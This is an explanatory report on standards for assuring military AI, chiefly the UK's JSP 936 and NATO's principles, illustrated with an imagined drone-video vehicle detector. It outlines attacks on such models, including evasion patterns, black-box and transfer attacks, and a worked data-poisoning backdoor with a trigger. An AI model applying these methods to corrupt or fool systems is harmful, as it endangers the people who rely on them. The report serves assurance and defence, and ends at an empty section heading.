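# Standards and frameworks for assuring military and safety-critical AI

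## Background on assurance, testing and hostile action

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Armed forces and safety regulators want it for artificial intelligence (AI), as they do for aircraft and software, and have written a growing body of rules for deciding when they have enough. The rules overlap a good deal but differ in how much a developer must show about an opponent's attempts to make the system fail.

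Assurance is weaker than a guarantee. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a primer from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes it from "ensurance", which promises an outcome, and from insurance, which reduces the loss after a bad one. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A well-assured system can therefore still fail, but the evidence justifies using it with a rough knowledge of how likely failure is and how serious the consequences would be.

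That evidence has to include attempts to make the system misbehave. Dstl warns that a developer who has found no negative evidence probably has not looked hard enough. How much evidence a system needs depends on the likelihood and consequence of failure, and on exposure, meaning how many copies are in service and for how long. A fleet of airliners needs far more evidence than a few devices on a brief trial. Assurance has to keep unsafe systems out of use without delaying beneficial ones too long, but in 2021 Dstl still considered "how much is enough?" an unanswered question.

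### The drone-video detector

From here on, this report uses one imaginary system as its example. A small unarmed drone films the ground and sends its video by radio to a command post. A neural network there, trained on thousands of labelled aerial pictures, draws a box around anything it classes as a military vehicle and attaches a confidence score. A human analyst looks at the boxes and as much of the rest of the picture as time allows, then reports what is there.

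The detector's mistakes can kill people even though it fires no weapons. A patrol may drive into an ambush because the detector missed a vehicle, and a box around a farmer's lorry may start a chain of reports that ends in a strike. An analyst who relies on the boxes may also stop searching the rest of the picture. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a January 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland defence research laboratory, recommends for reasons like these that testers measure the operator and the machine together.

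### The working vocabulary

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produce most of the evidence. The table follows Dstl's definitions of these four activities and adds the other terms that recur in the frameworks. The figures for the detector are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A check of one function against a pass-or-fail criterion | Does the detector box nine in ten of the tanks in a fixed set of clips? |
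| Evaluation | An overall judgement from many tests and from experimental use | After a month of trial flights, do analysts find vehicles sooner with it than without it? |
| Verification | A check against the specification | The miss rate is below the figure in the contract. |
| Validation | A check against the user's need | The boxes meet the contract but appear too late to help anyone. |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The stated conditions for which developers designed the system, and in which they have shown that it works | Daylight, open farmland, no snow, flying height of 200 to 800 metres |
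| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting | Patrols never treat an empty picture as proof of a clear road; orders and trial records support the claim. |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after controls are in place | Detector and analyst together still miss some vehicles under trees. |
| Authorisation | An accountable official's decision to allow use, with any conditions attached | A brigadier allows daylight reconnaissance and rules out target selection. |

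Usage of testing and assurance terms varies. US law defines "operational test" narrowly as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" with typical military users, so a laboratory run on stored clips would not count. *2.6 assurance and trustworthiness*, a chapter of NIST's catalogue of security controls, equates authorisation with a decision to accept risk, so the official who signs does not certify that the risk has gone.

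Evidence can also come from how a developer built the system. Dstl calls this process-based assurance and distinguishes it from product-based assurance, which comes mostly from TEVV. For the detector, records showing that two people independently labelled each training picture would be process evidence, and its miss rate would be product evidence. An assurance case normally contains both kinds.

### What force a document has

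Rules for military and safety-critical AI appear in several kinds of document that look alike but differ greatly in how binding they are. Principles state aims. For example, the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) lists reliability among its ethical principles for AI, but an inspector would need more than that word to know what to measure.

A directive orders people inside an organisation to do things. MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended good practice. The distinction matters when reading any framework, because people can decline to do what a "should" sentence recommends, however demanding it sounds.

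Technical standards contain detailed requirements that an engineer can check one by one. Most are voluntary until a law, a directive or a contract requires them. MOD, for example, requires compliance with its defence standards for system and software safety "where appropriate", so someone has to judge when they apply.

Guidance suggests ways to comply. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, states that its guidance is voluntary and has no force of law. Guidance can still influence a supplier who wants a contract. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the UK Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which sits beneath the MOD directive, an important sign of how the ministry expects suppliers to produce their evidence.

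A test manual sets out how to plan, run and record a trial. Testers must follow it when their own organisation has adopted it. It usually leaves others to decide how good a result must be.

### Why learned behaviour strains older methods

Conventional software assurance depends on linking a system's purpose, requirements, code and tests. Engineers begin with a clear statement of what the system should do, break it into smaller and more exact requirements, and write code to meet each one. Testers check the small pieces first and tie each result to the requirement above it, building up to a claim about the whole system.

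With machine learning, the chain breaks near the top. Nobody can specify pixel by pixel what a tank looks like from the air, so the detector's developers used examples instead. The training pictures therefore define much of the requirement, but imprecisely. Developers influence the result only indirectly, through the data, the type of network and the loss function (the formula that scores mistakes during training). Dstl singles out the loss function as a link that developers often overlook. If the formula penalises a missed tank and a box around a tractor equally, training will treat the two errors as equally bad, even if the army considers one worse. No line of code corresponds to "box tanks under partial cover", so a reviewer cannot check that requirement by reading the code.

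Testing has the same difficulty. A tester cannot calculate the right answer for a new picture by rule, so a person usually has to label it, which limits how many tests anyone can run. The choice of pictures matters as much as their number. Test images spread evenly across every level of brightness give good mathematical coverage but may still include no vehicle in snow. Dstl calls coverage of conditions that are meaningful in use "semantic" coverage.

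A failed test also gives developers little help in fixing the detector. They would add pictures and train it again, whereas a programmer can fix an ordinary bug by correcting the faulty line. The new version might fail at something the old one could do, so MOD requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after each update. Moving the detector to a different computer can also change its outputs, because processors small enough for field use often store numbers less precisely than the machines used in training.

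Data continues to affect a system's performance after it enters service. Accuracy drifts as the scene changes or adversaries adapt, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and a system that tested well can fail six months into use. Continuous monitoring is the usual answer, but it only partly solves the problem for the detector, because the log doesn't record a vehicle that both the network and the analyst missed.

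The older methods still apply to the hardware, the radio link and the conventional code around the network. Dstl points out that a simple conventional monitor can reduce the burden on the learned component. In this example, the monitor might hide the boxes and alert the analyst whenever a frame is too dark to judge. MOD calls the remaining difficulties "assurance risk" and forbids the use of AI where that risk is too great. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, pose a further problem because their developers train them for many tasks rather than one stated use, which leaves them without an obvious ODD.

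### Safety, security and hostile action

Safety is about preventing harm, and its methods developed largely around accidents, while security deals with people who cause failure on purpose. One definition in NIST's glossary lists protection against "unintentional errors" and resistance to "intentional penetration" as separate requirements. Specialists often divide along the same line. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue because no attacker causes it. A 2010 NATO definition, reproduced in SEBoK's *System Assurance (glossary)*, combines the two. It covers confidence that a system works as intended and that it has no exploitable vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone put them there deliberately. The combined definition suits AI better, because someone who corrupts the detector's training pictures breaches security, and the harm comes later as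 a safety failure.

Hostile action means anything an opponent does to make the system fail. The most studied form is evasion, in which the opponent alters the system's input so that it gives a wrong answer. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers and a face-recognition system with printed spectacle frames. Such attacks do not require a copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 tries, and that one who cannot submit pictures may develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the real one. Real attackers often use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, investigators found 100 deliberate evasions, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

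In data poisoning, an opponent plants corrupt examples in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The form that gives testers the most trouble is the backdoor, in which the corrupt examples share a trigger. Suppose someone adds pictures of tanks with orange panels, each labelled "lorry". The detector would learn to classify tanks with orange panels as lorries but would perform normally on all other tanks, so a test set without the panels would not reveal the backdoor.

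An opponent may also compromise the supply chain by tampering with a data set, software library or ready-made model before the developer receives it. Backdoors in ready-made models can survive further training by the buyer. The remaining two kinds of hostile action need no access to the model or its data. Jamming and dazzling degrade the sensor or the radio link. An opponent can also change tactics without interfering with the equipment, by working out what the system is good at finding and no longer presenting it.

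Each of these has non-hostile counterparts in accidents and natural change. Accidents are unintended faults and mistakes, and natural change is change in the world that happens independently of the system.

| Hostile action | What the opponent does | Similar accident | Similar natural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving input | Paints a pattern on vehicle roofs that suppresses the box | A loose tarpaulin hides the outline | Snow settles on the roofs |
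| Data poisoning | Plants mislabelled pictures in the training set | A tired labeller confuses two types of vehicle | Vehicles in the old pictures go out of service |
| Jammed or degraded sensor | Dazzles the camera or jams the radio link | The lens cracks | Fog comes down |
| Supply-chain compromise | Hides a backdoor in a model that the developer downloads | The supplier ships a corrupted file | Upkeep of a software library lapses as its volunteers move on |
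| Changed tactics | Moves tanks into barns and sets out decoys | A lost convoy ends up in a wood | Trees come into leaf |

Dstl classes inputs from faulty equipment and inputs from an attacker as two parts of the same operational domain, the range of inputs that a system should expect in service. The two can look identical to an analyst, but an attacker can adapt. A cracked lens stays cracked until someone replaces it, and fog forms regardless of anyone's plans. An opponent can time jamming to coincide with an attack, watch whether it worked and try something else if it did not, which weakens any forecast based on past failure rates.

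Assurance against hostile action starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack the system, what they know, what they can do and what they want. In a "white-box" attack the attacker knows everything about the model, and in a "black-box" attack little or nothing. Testers often assume a white-box attack to see the worst case. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and changes until it works. Owners try to find weaknesses before an attacker does by employing a red team, a group that attacks the system on their behalf.

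The threat set is the list of hostile actions that testers have tried against the system, and it may be much shorter than the threat model. An army might list roof patterns, poisoned pictures, jamming and decoys as threats to its detector but have enough time and range space to test only jamming.

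## The UK defence position: named officials accept a stated risk

In UK defence, named people decide whether to use an AI system whose testing is incomplete, such as an airborne detector tested against jamming but not against painted roofs. The ministry's existing rules on safety, security and law still apply, and JSP 936 adds requirements for AI. An official who has seen the evidence then accepts the remaining risk.

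### The ministry's case

MOD regards new technology as routine for armed forces. It already manages risk over the life of every military capability, with clear lines of accountability, and it tells its organisations to adapt those processes for AI rather than duplicate them. An engineer working on the drone-video detector would therefore still apply the defence standards for system and software safety, Def Stan 00-056 and 00-055, where relevant, and add whatever JSP 936 requires for the neural network.

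The ministry also doubts that one technical rule could cover everything that counts as AI in defence. JSP 936 applies to software that detects objects for surveillance, language models in personnel work, logistics planners and autonomous systems. MOD declines to set a scale of dependability for them. Instead, confidence in a system must match how much people rely on it, and the risk owner, the official who answers for a particular risk, judges whether the evidence is adequate. MOD publishes no list of permitted and forbidden systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, and that developers could probably make most concepts acceptable by designing in enough human control.

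This allows the use of AI that is useful but imperfect. Developers often cannot explain why a network gave a particular answer, but MOD argues that tests can still show the overall level of risk, which is enough to decide whether to use it. Where AI replaces a person or an older machine, its developers may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old. The detector's team could compare analysts who use the boxes with analysts who watch the raw video, and claim success if the first group misses no more vehicles than the second. This comparison is fair for problems such as fog and fatigue, but much weaker against an opponent, because a roof pattern designed to fool the network might have no effect on an analyst who does not rely on it.

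The Ministry of Defence's 2022 Defence AI Strategy states that AI in defence has no single overall owner, with head office setting policy and each business unit pursuing the AI most relevant to its work. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's progress report on responsible AI, credits JSP 936 with giving project teams more confidence to proceed and suppliers a clearer idea of what the ministry wants. Both effects are plausible, but the report gives no figures for them, and the ministry was assessing its own policy.

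### Five principles with duties attached

The ethical principles come from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement that accompanied the strategy. JSP 936 attaches duties to each principle.

The first principle, human-centricity, requires a team to identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess how it affects them. MOD distinguishes harmful effects from a capability's intended military effect, so a system does not fail the principle merely because it is a weapon. The second principle, responsibility, requires the team to state where people exercise control and who is accountable for each agreed use. If the army began using the detector to choose targets, the team would have to rewrite that statement.

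Understanding means that each group has the knowledge its role requires. The detector's analysts need to know how reliable a detection with a confidence score of 0.6 is, while a patrol commander may only need to know that the detector can miss vehicles. Bias and harm mitigation requires analysing data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias. For example, the detector might box one region's farm lorries far more often than another's because of the pictures its developers happened to have.

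MOD divides its fifth principle, reliability, into three properties. A reliable system meets its performance criteria, a robust one responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, and a secure one withstands both accidental data loss and adversaries. Teams must set performance targets for the operating context and show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. MOD expects teams to balance the principles against one another and accepts that military need may sometimes outweigh ethical risk, provided someone identifies and manages the consequences.

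### From a risk rating to a signature

Each project must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it when a material change alters the overall risk. Assessors combine the likelihood of a harm with its impact to reach one of five ratings, and paragraph 88 of JSP 936 sets the level of approval required for each rating.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
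| Major | A defence-level body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The Top Level Budget (TLB) organisation, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

The level does not depend on cost, so a cheap project can be referred to a minister. MOD also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects" (physical force, such as a strike) and in novel or contentious applications. If severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risk is present, the responsible people must safely halt development or deployment. An operational system that operates outside acceptable bounds must be withdrawn from use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

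The rating depends on residual risk, and MOD's definition assumes that the controls are "working as intended", so the rating may be too low if they aren't. Suppose the detector's developers rate the bare system as major because a missed vehicle could lead to an ambush. They then add two controls: patrols never treat an empty picture as a clear road, and the analyst searches the whole frame as well as the boxes. If both controls work, the rating might fall to moderate, and approval would move from a defence-level committee to the Army. But the analyst may come to rely on the boxes, and an opponent who knows about the second control can try to overload the analyst with decoys.

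Human review is the control most likely to appear on such a list, but its strength is uncertain. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) warns that review can become a rubber stamp, and cites reports from Gaza of officers who spent 20 seconds on a target that an algorithm had identified. Those reports concern another country's forces under wartime pressure and cannot show how British analysts would behave, but they give an assessor reason to want trial evidence about a human control before counting it in full.

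Outsiders cannot check how assessors choose between neighbouring ratings. Part 1 of JSP 936 contains the table but leaves the assessment framework to Part 2, the guidance volume. In July 2025, *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of AI ethics cards made in collaboration with Dstl, listed the Part 2 risk assessment toolkit as unavailable to the general public.

### Who owns what

Every TLB organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The Ministry of Defence says seventeen bodies had nominated one by October 2025, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the UK Hydrographic Office. RAISOs set up governance, oversee training and make sure staff can escalate worrying risks. They do not test or certify systems and are not responsible for system-level assurance. Most risks stay at local level, and the Senior Responsible Owner (SRO), the official in charge of a project,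 escalates the larger ones.

The "named official" is therefore several people. For the detector, an SRO would run the project, a risk owner would judge the evidence, and the Army or a more senior body would approve the use. The RAISO comes closest to personally accepting risk when a system moves between organisations, for instance from a research laboratory to a field unit. Under MOD's directive, the receiving organisation's RAISO must then understand and accept the risk of using it. This duty fits poorly with the ministry's later description of the role as "strategic and facilitative", since a facilitator who accepts a technical risk has to rely heavily on other people's evidence. The threshold for telling a RAISO about a project is also loose. SROs must report projects of "medium or high risk", a scale that does not match the five ratings in the approval table.

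Independent review is weaker than the approval table might suggest. Large or ethically risky projects "should" have an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism, but neither is compulsory. The ethics manager may also hold another job in the same organisation, such as safety or quality manager, if they can show competence and independence.

Each year, every TLB's executive board must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with evidence that an auditor could examine. The statement covers an organisation and its processes, and does not certify that any one system works. In its summary of the first round, the Ministry of Defence concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity, but reported that the greatest difficulty across all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. This shortage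 matters because the UK framework sets few technical thresholds and so depends on people who can tell good evidence from bad.

### Requirements on data, tests and use

JSP 936 is more specific about the engineering. The table groups the main provisions on data, verification and monitoring by the word MOD uses for each. Verification data is a dataset that a separate team uses to check the developers' results.

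| Stage | Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Produce separate training, test and verification data. Assure and record its origin, and keep it under configuration control. | Collect verification data separately where possible, with cases inside, on and beyond the edge of the ODD. Show that data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. |
| Verification and validation | Demonstrate the AI across its ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD. | Support any claim that testing was sufficient, for example with measures of how much of the ODD it covered. |
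| Use | Monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate. | Have a subject expert make additional checks on output that supports important or risky decisions. |

The duty to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD is demanding. The detector's ODD excludes snow, but its team would still have to show what happens when snow falls during a flight, and that the result is safe. The monitoring duty is much less demanding, since a team could defend a weekly or an annual check as "appropriate" and an inspector would have no required frequency to hold it to.

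MOD accepts that some AI cannot meet every requirement in JSP 936, even those worded as "must", and allows teams to tailor the directive if they assess and manage the added risk. In its cover note, MOD describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many supporting tools were still in development, and asks organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. MOD was candid about the state of the field in 2024, but this flexibility means a reader can learn little from a statement of compliance without a list of what the team tailored. Some duties are also hard to enforce. Staff must label products made with the help of AI, but Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that MOD keeps no central record of AI use in those documents.

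The MOD requires the same confidence in AI from suppliers as in AI it builds itself. Suppliers must demonstrate competence and explain why any third-party software they use has not undermined confidence in the result. MOD teams may need to fill gaps in the evidence themselves. That could be difficult for the most advanced American models, which, according to War on the Rocks, British evaluators can access only through trust and goodwill.

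### What the directive requires about hostile action

In paragraph 73, MOD's reliability principle includes protection against adversarial action and accidental data loss, and attention to how AI components affect the security of the wider system. Six later paragraphs contain most of the detail. The "attack surface" in paragraph 81 means all the points where an attacker could affect the system.

| Paragraph | Compulsory ("must") | Recommended ("should") |
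|---|---|---|
| 79 | Analyse reasonable security threats and vulnerabilities for the intended operating context. | Include the development environment, supply chains, data chains and any other reasonable route of attack. |
| 80 | Put in place appropriate guards and mitigations, to give appropriate confidence in security throughout development and use. | Cover every route of attack that the security analysis identified. |
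| 81 | Tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities. | Minimise the adversarial attack surface as far as reasonably practicable. |
| 193 | None | Include in risk analyses the reasonably predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with, in benign and adversarial environments, and operation beyond the ODD. |
| 197 | Analyse conventional security risks and the potential for adversaries to interfere with the AI's performance, and include the security of development data. | None |
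| 209 | Assure behaviour wherever the AI may reasonably leave its ODD, which for many defence uses may include adversarial causes. Consider carefully how it should fail. | Match the confidence sought to the acceptable ethical, safety, security and mission risk. |

Together these clauses cover most of the hostile actions that could affect the detector. Paragraph 197 names misleading inputs and data poisoning, and paragraph 79 adds the supply chain. Elsewhere, MOD requires teams that buy a civil robot or autonomous vehicle to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and to test it for those differences, with particular attention to adversaries. A team that ignored hostile action altogether would clearly breach the directive.

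JSP 936 does not set an attack budget, which is a limit on what the attacker in a test may do, such as the number of tries or the size of a change to the picture. It also sets no pass level for performance under attack and does not require a red team. Two detector teams could therefore both list painted roofs in their security analysis and comply with paragraph 79 after very different amounts of testing. One might try ten patterns that a member of staff sketched in an afternoon, while the other might give specialists a copy of the network and a month to find the most effective pattern. The second team would probably find more weaknesses and, under paragraph 81, would have to report them all. The first would send its risk owner a shorter and more reassuring list, because the duty covers only *known* vulnerabilities.

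The directive gives risk owners ample authority to refuse weak evidence, and an experienced one would ask how each team had searched. But it does not specify what a less experienced risk owner should ask for. MOD leaves this open because, it says, the breadth of technologies makes prescription neither possible nor appropriate. For example, a pixel limit that suits an image classifier would be meaningless for a logistics planner. This is a sound argument against a single number for all AI, but MOD could still ask each project to state its own attack budget and pass level before testing begins. The ministry's internal security policies may go further, but the public edition of JSP 936 replaces references to them with a placeholder. MOD maintains that these omissions do not materially affect the directive's content.

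Paragraph 209 raises the choice between a system that "fails safe", which stops or retreats to a harmless state, and one that "fails operational", which carries on, perhaps with reduced performance. If the detector fails safe, it hides its boxes when the picture looks abnormal and prompts the analyst to search by eye. An opponent who learns this can dazzle the camera just before an attack, so that the army loses the detector when it most needs it. If the detector fails operational, it keeps drawing boxes that the opponent may have corrupted. The right choice depends on what the unit can do without the detector, which is a good reason to leave it to someone who knows the mission. That person needs test results for both designs under attack, but the directive does not specify the tests.

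### The 2026 handbook and the overdue revision

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, published in 2026, gives teams a more practical way to meet these duties. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook follows the life of a system and treats assurance as a repeating cycle. It supplies templates for model cards, which are short documents, kept up to date, that record a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. System cards do the same for the whole system and its environment, and are meant to be a single agreed record of system-level risk. For the detector, the model card might give the miss rate on open farmland, and the system card would also cover the radio link, the screen and the analyst.

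JSP 936 already required that, before a team reuses a model, the team's risk owner has enough information about the model's assumptions, weaknesses and ODD to understand the risk. The standard cards make that information easier to find and audit. The handbook also maps the recommended activities, the evidence each one needs and the escalation routes between developers, SROs, RAISOs and their organisations. Whittaker notes that suppliers need not appoint their own RAISO, and that the section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when he wrote. He mentions no attack budget or compulsory red team in his short legal briefing, although the handbook itself may cover testing in more detail.

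The Ministry of Defence (MOD) undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 edition was due by November 2026. Version 1.1 appears to have still been the current public edition in December 2026. The MOD had also planned to develop Part 2 during 2024 and had circulated preliminary guidance internally, but it does not seem to have published a complete Part 2. In October 2025 it promised that the policy would evolve with the technology but gave no date. *AI in defence*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, still treats JSP 936 as the main UK framework for responsible use. The briefing was written after the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers demonstrate their models, went live in March 2026.

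That framework now faces pressure for both stricter testing and faster delivery. In October 2026, War on the Rocks published a call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. JSP 936 already requires much testing inside the ministry, so the case for change is strongest for tests against an opponent and for publishing results. Ministers, meanwhile, want AI in service sooner. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* (June 2026) announced a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce that reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It is unclear whether those exemptions cover the approvals in paragraph 88.

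## The NATO and European position: common principles, national certification

JSP 936 binds British forces and their suppliers, but a British patrol may well receive warnings from another country's drone-video detector. The patrol's commander then needs some reason to trust a system that no British official approved. NATO members have agreed six principles for military AI and left most certification, the formal confirmation that a system meets set requirements, to each state. The European Union also leaves approval of purely military AI to its member states.

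### The case for dividing the work

A government that uses force has to answer for the result. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), written by a working group, explains that military buyers usually take over a system's risk and ownership formally from the supplier, because the use of force is a prerogative of the state. If an international body certified the detector, it would take on none of that responsibility. The paper adds that allies have different legal traditions and security priorities, which makes uniform rules hard to agree on. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a complete certification file would describe the roof patterns that defeat the detector, and few governments would want every ally to hold a copy.

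Purely national rules make it harder for allies to connect their systems and fight together. NATO presents its principles as a source of coherence that helps them do so. If every ally tests a system for a stated use and makes sure that people can switch it off, a multinational headquarters can plan around the system without repeating the whole assessment. Each state still chooses its own tests and keeps sensitive results to itself.

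A certificate reveals little about the evidence behind it. One ally might certify its detector as reliable after trials against camouflaged tanks, and another after a week of filming its own lorries in good weather. A third country that receives boxes from both could not tell from the certificates that the tests differed. Common principles therefore support trust only if allies also share test methods, or at least a summary of what they tested.

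### Six Principles of Responsible Use

Defence ministers endorsed the principles in October 2021 as part of NATO's first AI strategy. They apply to every type of AI that NATO and its members develop or consider deploying. The allies treat them as a baseline that does not replace existing legal obligations. The last column of the table applies the principles to the detector.

| Principle | What NATO and its members commit to | A possible application |
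|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable | Lawyers decide whether the boxes may inform a strike. |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | A named analyst answers for each report. |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI appropriately understandable, with validation at NATO or national level | A log links every box to a video frame and a version of the model. |
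| Reliability | Define the uses, and test safety, security and robustness within them | Trials match the approved use and resume after each retraining. |
| Governability | Allow people to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system | The analyst can turn off the boxes. |
| Bias mitigation | Take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Developers compare false alarms between regions. |

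The UK's five principles largely overlap with NATO's, but NATO lists lawfulness and the ability to switch a system off as separate principles. Both lists rely heavily on the word "appropriate", so whoever applies them decides the standard of proof.

### What the reliability principle implies about an opponent

Of NATO's principles, reliability covers testing in the most detail. It commits members to "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to "testing and assurance within those use cases across their entire life cycle". This testing includes "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so a national certificate is enough.

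Under this wording, the tests depend heavily on how an army describes the use case. If it describes the detector's use as "finding vehicles in daylight over open farmland", testers could use ordinary traffic. If it writes "finding vehicles that an enemy is trying to hide", they would need nets, decoys and painted roofs. The principle does not require the second description, but it lists security among the properties to test, and a security test needs some kind of attacker. Testing the detector only against bad weather would therefore fall short under either description, but the team can decide which attackers to include.

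The reference to the entire life cycle also matters for hostile action. Data poisoning happens before the first trial, a corrupted software library may arrive with an update, and an opponent can study the detector once it is in service. A single test before deployment would miss much of this.

An opponent can also force a system out of its stated use, for instance by covering the farmland with smoke. The reliability principle does not require testing under such conditions, whereas JSP 936 requires teams to demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD. The governability principle helps in part, because an analyst who sees odd results can turn the system off. This works badly when an opponent successfully hides a tank, because the analyst sees an apparently empty image and has no reason to suspect a fault.

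Elsewhere in the strategy, NATO expects states and other groups to exploit defects in allied AI, and commits its members to strive to protect that AI from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage". It also recommends security certification requirements for AI, such as threat analysis frameworks and tailored audits for "stress-testing". These are close to a threat model and a red team, but NATO words them as "should" statements, sets no deadline, and does not specify what the audits would contain.

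### The review board and its certification standard

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which defence ministers endorsed in October 2022, was the obvious candidate for that work. Each member country nominates one person from government, a university, a company or civil society. The board's job is to turn the six principles into practical tools and to give allies a place to compare methods. NATO also requires it to avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", so its members are accountable for delay as well as for weak controls.

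The board met on 7 February 2023 to begin work on a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO (2023) announced that the standard would include quality controls and help companies and institutions check their projects against international law and NATO's values. It was due to be complete by the end of that year. NATO was then piloting AI for uses including imagery analysis, so a standard would have been relevant to systems much like the detector.

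NATO planned a "process standard", which would provide what Dstl calls process-based assurance. Such a standard might require the detector's developers to write down a threat model and record the source of each training picture. A certificate would then confirm that they had done so, but would not show how many painted tanks the detector missed. Project owners would also periodically assess their own compliance with the principles.

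Only NATO's own commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise, must comply with the standard "once issued". National governments may adopt the board's tools if they wish, so a national army could field the detector without following the standard.

The board appears to have missed its deadline by a wide margin. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on 30 November 2026, has a long timeline that records the start of work on the standard in February 2023 but has no entry for its completion or issue. The page still describes the board as the focal point for responsible AI. NATO could have issued the standard without adding it to the timeline, but that would be strange, since the timeline includes the first meeting.

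NATO normally settles technical matters among its members through standardisation agreements (STANAGs). A catalogue of NATO standards in force, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in August 2026, includes STANAG 1008 on the voltages and frequencies of warships' electrical systems and STANAG 1135 on interchangeable fuels. Engineers from two navies can check their ships against STANAG 1008 before connecting a cable. NATO's AI strategies and innovation page mention no equivalent for AI, so it is unconfirmed whether an AI-specific STANAG exists. In 2021 NATO undertook to work with international standards bodies so that military and civil AI standards would be consistent.

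### Shared test centres and the 2026 digital strategy

NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024 that puts more emphasis on testing facilities. One of its aims is to establish the main parts of an Alliance-wide "TEV&V landscape" (NATO's abbreviation for TEVV). These include laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies that allies can find and use, as well as common advice on how to test. NATO wants these facilities to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe to use and consistent with the six principles, under varied technical and operational conditions.

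The plan relies on test centres affiliated with the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO agency that supports companies developing new technology. According to NATO, DIANA doubled its network in March 2024 to 182 test centres, which together with its accelerator sites cover 28 countries. The centres cover many technologies, so the total does not show how many could competently attack a neural network. NATO acknowledged in 2024 that it needed to better understand how mature the available testing and certification services were. It promised common advice in the form of "a baseline recommendation of best practices", which national authorities would be free not to follow.

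The 2024 strategy adds little on attacks against the allies' own models. Its section on adversarial interference covers disinformation, international norms and strategic foresight instead. Since the revision builds on the 2021 strategy, the earlier recommendation of stress tests presumably stands. The allies gave no date for the tests and reported no progress on them.

Testing at NATO level has since begun in a narrower field, with a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia launching its first TEVV campaign in March 2026. In July 2026 allies announced a marketplace for counter-drone equipment, in which NATO intends every system to be "NATO-tested". If buyers come to rely on that label, NATO will have moved towards common certification for one class of product, but its innovation page does not yet explain what a system must do to pass. Allies are also under pressure to move quickly. Under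 a plan that leaders endorsed in June 2025, they aim to bring new technology into service within 24 months at most, with help from NATO on how to "accept risk".

NATO's Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 calls for faster and wider use of AI in the alliance's digital services "with consideration for" the six principles. This wording is looser than the 2021 commitment to act "in accordance with" them, although the new strategy covers digital services and does not claim to amend the old one. It also calls for changes to operational and security accreditation, the approval a system needs before it joins a network, so that new products reach users sooner. It contains no test requirements specific to AI and does not mention the review board.

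The digital strategy does make common rules compulsory once a member country joins the shared networks that NATO sets up for consultation and operations. Until then, its provisions are only advice. It also calls for cyber security testing and secure supply-chain practices to be part of the engineering standards for NATO's systems. An ally that connected its detector to these networks would therefore have to meet common rules for data formats, access and security. Those checks would show that the detector's boxes reached the right headquarters unaltered, but not whether each box contained a tank or whether any tank had evaded detection.

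### The European Union's exclusion and the agency's white paper

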